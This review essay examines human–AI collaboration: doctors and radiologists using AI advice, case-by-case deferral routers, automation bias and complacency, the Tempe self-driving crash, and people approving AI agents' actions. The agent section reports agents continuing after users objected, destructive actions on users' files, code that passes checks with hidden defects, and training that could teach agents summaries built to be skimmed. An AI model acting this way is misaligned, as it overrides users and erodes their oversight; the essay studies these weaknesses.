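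In the model, underweighting the program's advice wastes some of it, but on its own never makes a decision worse. Double counting can make decisions worse, so training radiologists to trust the program more could increase the harm in cases like this one. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

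Ideally combining the program's output with the radiologists' readings would have raised the score modestly, from 0.85 for the program alone to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The program was an academic one from 2019, and a better one could leave less for radiologists to add, unless they have information that it lacks.

### Doctors using language models

An early trial found little benefit from giving doctors a language model, although being able to ask it questions and argue back might be expected to make its advice easier to use. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or alongside GPT-4, a model released in 2023. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 were senior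 doctors and 24 were still in training, and that each had an hour for up to six cases.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a secondary analysis, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated advantage over the physicians without it was 16 points, though the interval was wide (2 to 30).

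The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The last two resemble what the clinicians in Campagner's data did. The comparison also favors the model somewhat, because a written case supplies facts that a doctor would normally have to collect from the patient.

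Physicians gained more in a separate trial on managing patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 physicians worked through five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The higher scores are clear evidence of augmentation, though some of the gain could come from the extra time.

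*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined AI advice in ordinary hospital work. It tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient deaths.

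That is encouraging for the hospital's workflow, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists and the program do better together than either would alone. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned when the program is right, or because they stopped checking it as carefully. Deaths are too crude a measure to distinguish these explanations, since a patient's survival depends on much more than the reading of a scan.

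### Could better design produce synergy?

Many researchers, including Vaccaro and colleagues, take the shortfall as a reason to design better teams. On this view, teams fall short because people and machines make the same errors, the interfaces are poor, or nobody has trained the people to use the advice. We can now check each explanation against some evidence.

Errors that a person and an AI share limit how well they can do together, but that limit is often well above what either achieves alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. Groups of three raters, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time.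 The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Neither interface that Shi and colleagues tried captured that gain. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, to keep raters from simply accepting its top answer. In the other, Google's Gemini model split the question into smaller parts, answered those where it had high confidence and left the rest to the rater. On questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

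In terms of the review formula, the help raised *c* and lowered *o*. The Gemini group scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but chance could explain a gap that small. The study also did not isolate the effect of the interfaces, because the comparisons between groups were observational and, on two sets of questions, the models working alone could search the web while the assistants could not. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an interface by overall accuracy, because a small gain can hide the loss of the corrections that people were there to make.

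The case for training is more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study gave participants one session, about 30 questions and no practice, and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though the interval for the result with feedback ran from −0.28 to 0.34, which includes zero.

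Feedback appeared to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss when people got no feedback (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11) and a gain when they did (+0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback may have helped people learn which explanations to believe. But the gain is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

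Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded each answer in order. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were if the task gave them useful clues. Following the AI would bring a team closer to its accuracy, but the team can exceed that accuracy only if people also learn where the AI fails. That is hard in many jobs. A radiologist who wrongly clears a scan, for example, may hear about it months later or never.

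A more basic change is to divide the task between the person and the AI instead of asking the person to review complete answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the task in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 was too uncertain to rely on (interval −0.42 to 0.87). The 2026 update also links dividing the work to greater synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that link as a hypothesis for controlled experiments, because they tested many study features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

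In the radiology experiment, radiologists benefited from the clinical history, which the program could not read, but on average did not benefit from the program's opinion on an image they had already examined. This suggests that dividing the work might help. A hospital could let the program assess the image and ask the radiologist whether the patient's history changes the diagnosis. The hospital would still have to compare the results with those of the program alone, because the radiologist could still change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

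## Deciding case by case who handles it

A hospital can let a program report some X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist. This is **deferral**, a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Deferral mixes the three arrangements. The program replaces the radiologist on the cases it keeps, because nobody checks them. The radiologist handles the others alone or, if she also sees the program's advice, with assistance.

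The study by Shi and colleagues suggested that a team could gain a lot from knowing in each case whether to trust the person or the machine. A deferral system tries to make that judgement automatically, before a person spends any time on the case.

### The predictor, the router and the costs

A deferral system has two working parts. The *predictor* produces an answer, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". The *router*, which researchers call the rejector, decides whether that answer stands or a person decides instead. Developers attach a cost to each outcome and train the router to keep the total low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, wrote the total as a sum over all cases, which in simplified notation is:

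total cost = Σ [(1 − *s*) × ℓ(*y*, *m*) + *s* × ℓ(*y*, *d*) + *s* × *γ*]

Here *y* is the true answer, *m* is the machine's answer and *d* is the person's. The function ℓ gives the loss from an answer when the truth is *y*. The router sets *s* to 0 to leave a case with the machine and to 1 to defer it to the person. Each case therefore adds the loss from the machine's answer if the machine keeps it, or the loss from the person's answer plus *γ*, a penalty for using the person's time, if the router defers it.

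Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used the same structure but let both costs vary from case to case. They proved that if every error costs the same and review is free, the best router defers whenever

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(machine is right | *x*)

where *x* is everything the machine can see about the case. If a review costs *c*, as a fraction of the cost of an error, the person's chance of being right must exceed the machine's by at least *c*. She may know things that *x* leaves out, such as what the patient told her, but the router has to decide before she looks. It can only estimate how well she does on cases that look like this one to the machine.

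To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program scores each possible diagnosis and the option to defer. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis and, if the person got that past case right, the score for deferring as well. Developers therefore need the person's past answers as well as the correct ones.

### Why the machine's confidence is not enough

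A simpler system hands a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. Madras and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to deferral only if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Their counterexample is melanoma without the usual dark pigment, which a program may often miss but a doctor may miss even more often. Suppose the program is right on 70% of such cases and the doctor on 60%. A threshold of 80% would send them all to the doctor and produce more errors. The same threshold would leave a case with the program if its confidence was 90%, even if the doctor gets 98% of similar cases right.

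A person's weaknesses can also affect what the predictor should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients whom a simple program cannot diagnose with one rule. The expert diagnoses the larger group perfectly. If developers train the program alone, it does badly on both groups. If they train it together with the router, the router can send the larger group to the expert and the program can specialise in the smaller one. A hospital that buys a finished program usually can't retrain it, so it can train only the router.

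### Three cases with different answers

Suppose an error costs 100, an unaided review costs 2, and a review with the machine's advice costs 2.5 because it takes a little longer. The expected cost of each choice is 100 times its error rate, plus the cost of any review:

| Case | Machine | Person alone | Person with advice | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 4% errors, cost 4 | 6% errors, cost 8 | 3% errors, cost 5.5 | Machine |
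| Image with a misleading artefact | 20% errors, cost 20 | 6% errors, cost 8 | 9% errors, cost 11.5 | Person alone |
| Faint shadow | 12% errors, cost 12 | 10% errors, cost 12 | 5% errors, cost 7.5 | Person with advice |

On the clear image, the person with advice makes the fewest errors, but lowering the error rate by one percentage point saves only 1, and her review costs 2.5. The choice would change if an error cost more than 250. The router's decision therefore depends on the cost assigned to an error, which somebody at the hospital has to set, ideally with separate figures for misses and false alarms.

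The machine misreads the artefact, and its advice raises the person's error rate from 6% to 9%, so the router should hide the advice from her. With the faint shadow, the machine and the unaided person are equally good choices, so deferring to the person is worthwhile only if the router can send the advice along with the case.

### Tests on past medical images

Even routing cases by the program's confidence can work. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a program gave confident answers about pneumonia for over half of the test X-rays, and a group of radiologists decided the rest. The combination was more accurate than either the program or the radiologists alone.

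CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023), also takes the clinicians' accuracy into account. It uses the program's confidence score for an image and learns from past cases whether the program or the clinicians were more often right at similar scores. The researchers compared it with UK breast screening, where two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

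Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes these as "hypothetical medical settings". The test was retrospective, so it could not show how people read images when a machine has already removed the easy ones. That question is left to the later trials that route mammograms in working clinics. CoDoC is also limited because it relies on one score. It treats two images with the same score alike, even if clinicians read one kind well and the other poorly.

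*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring of the liver, while an AI program was better at recognising early scarring. A system that chose between them needed a radiologist for 73.7% to 92.0% fewer scans.

### Choosing whether to show the advice

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, gave the router all three choices in the table above. For each of 14 findings on a chest X-ray, it could accept the AI's answer, the radiologists' unaided answer or their answer with AI advice. The study used 324 X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without that advice, apparently the same images as in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

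The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with advice 92.3%. Deferral with guidance sent 38.2% of cases to radiologists and reached 97.5%, cutting the error rate from 7.7% for radiologists with advice to 2.5%. Classic deferral, in which the router could choose only between the AI and unaided radiologists, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

A gain that large needs close examination. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one composite reader. That composite is probably more consistent than a single radiologist on duty, and pooling hides the individual differences that a router is supposed to use. The dataset is also small, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system missed more disease or less.

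It is more puzzling that a router given only the name of the disease, with no image and no output from the AI, tied for the best score. Such a router can't tell an easy X-ray from a hard one, so it can only pick one reader for each disease. In principle, that could produce the whole gain. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time on one disease and radiologists 86%, and on another disease the figures are reversed. Each averages 92%, but a router that sends each disease to its better reader scores 98%. For the AI and the unaided radiologists to reach 97.5% this way, their accuracy would have to differ by about 11 points on the average disease, with each ahead on some. Sun and colleagues chart accuracy by disease, but they don't report what picking the best reader for each would score.

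But if the gap between the readers is that wide, classic deferral should have achieved much of the same gain. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new cases. That explanation is weak if learning one choice for each of 14 diseases is enough. The extra option of guidance doesn't clearly explain the difference either. The researchers simulated readers for two larger datasets, aiming to match the pattern in the original data, and the simulated advised radiologists fell between the AI and unaided radiologists on all but 7% to 14% of cases. If that means one or two diseases out of 14, advice could rarely have been the best choice. Advised radiologists would have to beat both alternatives by more than 38 points on each of two diseases to raise the average by 5.5 points.

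Choosing a reader by disease may therefore explain the 97.5%, and classic deferral may have scored poorly because its router failed to learn. To help settle this, the researchers could use the training cases to pick the best reader for each disease, once with the guidance option and once without, and then score those picks on the test cases.

Results from the larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, can't settle the question. Deferral with guidance scored 98.8% and 96.9%, classic deferral 95.0% and 95.3%, and the best single reader 91.0% and 94.0%. But neither dataset included readings with AI advice. Sun and colleagues simulated those readings and the AI's own answers by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the disease. This built in the pattern that a router can exploit by knowing only the disease.

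A hospital might still find such a router useful, because a list of 14 choices is easy to inspect. But it would save less work than the share of deferred decisions suggests. If the list gave five diseases to radiologists, they would make only 36% of the decisions but would still have to open every X-ray.

### When neither party knows enough

Deferral can also fail because one party has to give the whole answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses, each matching one combination of two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows only the first fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows only the second, perhaps from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities but has to guess between them, so accuracy can't exceed 50%, however cases are assigned. A machine that asked the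 doctor for the second fact and combined it with the first would always be right.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second predictor that uses the person's input, and a rule for when to ask for it. If people can give input on only 10% of cases, the rule picks the 10% where it should reduce error most. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues pointed to a similar division of work.

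### When reviewers are scarce or slow

The rules so far treat each case separately and assume a reviewer is always free, but sending her one case may mean she can't take another. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best policy under a fixed limit gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price" for their time. This penalty rises until the number of cases each party receives fits the limit.

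In the table of three cases, giving the artefact to the person alone instead of the machine lowers the cost by 12, and giving her the faint shadow with advice lowers it by 4.5. If she has time for only one of them, she should take the artefact. Adding a shadow price of 6 to each review gives the same result, because an advised review of the faint shadow then costs 13.5, compared with 12 for the machine. The machine keeps the faint shadow, even though it errs on such cases 12% of the time, because the reviewer's time does more good on the artefact.

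A fixed share does not change with the number of cases already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that takes the queue into account. It defers a case only when the expected penalty for a machine error exceeds the penalty for review plus the penalty for the extra delay that the case will cause. Suppose the machine has an 8% chance of error, an error carries a penalty of 100, and review carries a penalty of 2. The expected error penalty is then 8. With an empty queue, the extra delay might add 1, for a total of 3, so the router defers. With 20 cases waiting, the delay might add 9, for a total of 11, so the router accepts the machine's answer.

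In tests with a small language model on medical questions, this made no difference when reviewers could finish each case before the next arrived, but it mattered when cases piled up. The method assumes that reviewers are always right. It also means that on a busy day the router lets through answers it would have sent for review on a quiet one. A hospital could prevent this for its most dangerous errors by requiring review of certain cases however long the queue is, but it would need enough staff to review them.

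### When reviewers get tired

A reviewer's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% by late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a router that takes account of when a case arrives and whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The system scored 0.837, compared with 0.792 for ordinary deferral and 0.5 for guessing. They took the daily pattern of tiredness from a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real department could be smaller.

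They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from accounting for the usual pattern of decline. In the simulated version of this task, a router that received no feedback on whether the person's answers were right lost at most 0.36 points. A department whose staff tire predictably might therefore get much of the gain by adjusting the router by time of day, without keeping a record of each person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to monitor workers.

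Each case the router sends takes the reviewer's time and also tires her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that considers how many cases she has already handled. It can leave borderline cases to the machine early in the shift so that she is still alert for harder ones later. The method was tested with simulated reviewers, who improved as they warmed up and then declined. It was more accurate than older methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the work the machine handled. However, the simulated reviewers never recovered during a session, and when tired they were no more likely to err on a hard image than on an easy one. Real fatigue may reduce accuracy most on hard cases, which are the ones a router tends to send.

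When a reviewer tires, both methods give more work to the machine. That makes sense only if the machine is reliable on the extra cases. Otherwise, it will make errors that she is no longer checking for.

### When conditions change

A router learns from a particular machine, group of people and mix of cases, and any of these can change. If an experienced radiologist leaves, the router may keep sending cases in her speciality to a colleague who is worse at them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need retraining each time the staff changes. It lists every diagnosis that remains plausible for an image. If there is only one, it accepts the machine's answer, and if there are several, it picks the person with the best record of telling those diagnoses apart. A new reviewer only needs to label a small set of test images. The method needed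 up to 91.3% fewer labels from each person than learned routers, although the reviewers in its medical test were synthetic.

The list is guaranteed to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. But that rate is an average over all cases, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set up the system. Accuracy may be lower than 95% on the images with a single plausible diagnosis, which no person sees.

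*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows how a confidence score can mislead as conditions change. Raising the score required to accept an answer should make the accepted answers more accurate, but this works only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. In a test on film ratings, where tastes changed over time, a score based on how much past data the system had broke this condition as often as random selection. Scores that compared several models or favoured recent data did better but didn't fully solve the problem. Film ratings are very different from medicine, and the work is a preprint by a single author at a company. Still, the explanation applies to medicine too, because a large number of old cases is a poor guide to how a program will perform after a hospital replaces its scanners.

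The most dangerous failure occurs when the router badly underestimates the machine's error rate. Suppose new scanners raise that rate to 30% on one type of image, but the router still estimates it at 1%. The router compares an expected cost of 1 with a cost of 8 for review and leaves every image to the machine, although the true expected cost is 30. Since nobody reviews those images, nobody finds the errors, and the router gets no data to correct its estimate.

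The same problem can arise even when conditions don't change. Saketos and colleagues note that a router may stop deferring similar cases too soon if the first few answers it sends for review happen to be right. Their router therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, and keeps deferring until there is enough evidence to stop. A router can also misjudge people this way. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to her to check.

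A hospital can apply this idea by sending a random sample of the accepted cases to a reviewer. Suppose the machine keeps 1,000 images a day and a radiologist checks 20 of them. If the machine's error rate rises from 1% to 4%, she should find about four errors in a five-day week instead of one. By then, about 200 wrong reports will have gone out instead of 50. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but would use some of the time that deferral was meant to save. For changes the hospital can foresee, such as a new scanner or a patient outside the operating domain, it is safer to send all affected cases to a person until there is evidence that the machine can handle them.

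## Why supervisors miss a machine's errors

In supervised automation, the supervisor is meant to catch the errors that deferral leaves unchecked, but can look straight at an error and still let it pass.

### A missed fault

Suppose a radiologist supervises the X-ray program whose reports go out after ten minutes unless she holds them back. It writes 240 reports in an eight-hour shift, and two of them are wrong. In the first hour she opens every image, forms her own view and agrees with the program 30 times in a row. By late morning she reads the report first and opens the image to confirm it. In the afternoon surgeons start calling with questions, and she checks the queue between calls. At three o'clock the program reports a normal chest for a patient whose lung has partly collapsed. She looks at the image for a few seconds, sees the normal chest she expects and lets the report go out.

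Any of these could explain the miss:

- **Automation bias**: the report said "normal", and she gave it more weight than the image. Psychologists call a miss like this an omission error, and following wrong advice a commission error.
- **Complacency**: the program had been right all day, so she gave her attention to the telephone.
- **The low-prevalence effect**: people miss targets that seldom appear, and she had seen no faults for hours.

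The hospital could tell these causes apart by showing her the image again under different conditions. If she finds the collapsed lung when the image comes without a report, the report probably misled her. If she finds it when the telephone isn't ringing, she was distracted. If she finds it in a batch where half the reports are wrong, she missed it because faulty reports were rare.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this low-prevalence effect occurs even when no machine is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools among pictures of everyday objects, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The errors of a more reliable machine are therefore harder to catch, but the machine can still be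 safer overall. At those miss rates, a supervisor would miss 16 errors per thousand cases if the machine erred in 10% of them, and three if it erred in 1%.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people with whatever the designers could not automate. They also ask the operator to check a machine they installed because it does the job better than she does. Monitoring is tiring, and she gets less practice at the work itself. She also needs more training than before, because she now steps in only when something unusual happens.

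### Evidence from simulators, clinics and a test track

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

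When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the machine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended partly on how people chose to divide their attention, and the phone calls that interrupt the radiologist matter as much as her trust in the program. But monitoring for half an hour with nothing else to do is much easier than monitoring through an eight-hour shift with two faults in it.

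In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

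The students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore does not explain why they missed its errors, and telling supervisors a machine's true error rate may do little to make them check it.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it answered an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct answers on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20 events in 100. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is apparently the published account of the same experiment, and its abstract states that people without the aid did better.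 The NASA figures support that only for the events where the aid failed.

Experts also miss a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category they were told an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the drop in accuracy could come from differences between the images, since nobody read them without a suggestion. The rarity of errors is unlikely to explain the drop, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

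These radiologists followed advice much more readily than those in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, who gave it too little weight. The tasks may explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested answer and had to pick one category, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. Agarwal's radiologists gave probabilities, so they could move part of the way towards the program's estimate.

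A supervisor who watches a machine closely may still fail to step in when it errs. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track study at Volvo Cars in which drivers supervised a car that steered and braked for itself. After a long stretch without trouble, the car failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, and almost 30% of the drivers hit it. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites this figure as a sign of how readily people trust machines. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and some got reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel. The reminders kept their eyes on the road but didn't prevent the crashes.

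### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

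The safety operator behind the wheel was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. According to the NTSB, her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. An alarm that sounded when the operator looked away from the road might have helped in Tempe, but it would not have helped the Volvo drivers, who were already looking at the obstacle.

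### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Many agents ask the user to approve each step, but the user is usually trying to get their own work done while monitoring the agent.

Supervisors may also be unable to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command *python3 setup.py*, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do. A few reports had both problems.

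Sometimes a person notices the problem but can't stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but the user had no real chance to intervene before the action took effect. In another 25, the agent continued or went further after the user objected. These counts don't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody counted the sessions without trouble.

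The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the way agents are now designed makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. They also interrupt users with so many requests that users stop paying close attention, a problem known as **approval fatigue**. The paper also argues that people who hand their work to agents gradually lose the judgement and skill they need to check it.

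Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse without any developer intending it. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the next agent on it, the agent learns to write summaries that are easy to skim, and users check them even less. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper reviews other people's evidence and does not measure this effect.

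*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both develop agents, call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. The largest published figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and concern Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

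Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop), rather than giving up oversight. The figures fit that reading but can't confirm it. Users stopped the agent for many reasons, including its slowness, and the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

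Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, so this rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. It doesn't show that users trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

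In a test for Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The test measures detection better than approval rates do, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic does not report randomizing where the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been disproportionately people who click quickly. The company also used the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic check.

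An independent laboratory study found less neglect but still many missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect, such as a failure on an unusual input. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks.

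Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although fixing it would itself have taken some of the extra time. They also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged supervision by clicks and keystrokes could mistake this for idleness.

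The study gives limited support to Mitchell and colleagues. It shows people taking part without checking properly, but programmers with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects. They might have done worse if long use had badly damaged their judgement. But the study had only 36 participants and no measurements over time, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

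### Which remedies help people catch errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two possible remedies, training and a second crew member, in another flight experiment. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the machine's wrong instructions but did not help them notice events it had failed to announce. Crews of two missed as many of those events as people working alone. A second operator in Tempe might still have discouraged the use of a phone, but the experiment did not test that effect.

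Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only by looking back through the data, though, and those pilots may just have been more careful.

Explanations give a supervisor more to check, but they can also persuade the supervisor to accept a wrong answer. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues linked them to worse team performance when people got no feedback on their answers. An agent's explanations also give the supervisor more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies on how to display an agent's steps. They conclude that showing the process is important but has shortcomings, partly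 because users bring their own assumptions and change their minds about what counts as correct.

Displaying a machine's confidence might direct attention to the cases where its confidence is low, but it can't help with errors made with high confidence, such as the report of a normal chest. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing the AI's confidence helped people to trust it more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate.

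Better evidence supports asking people for their own judgement first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. The designs also took more effort to use, and people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most.

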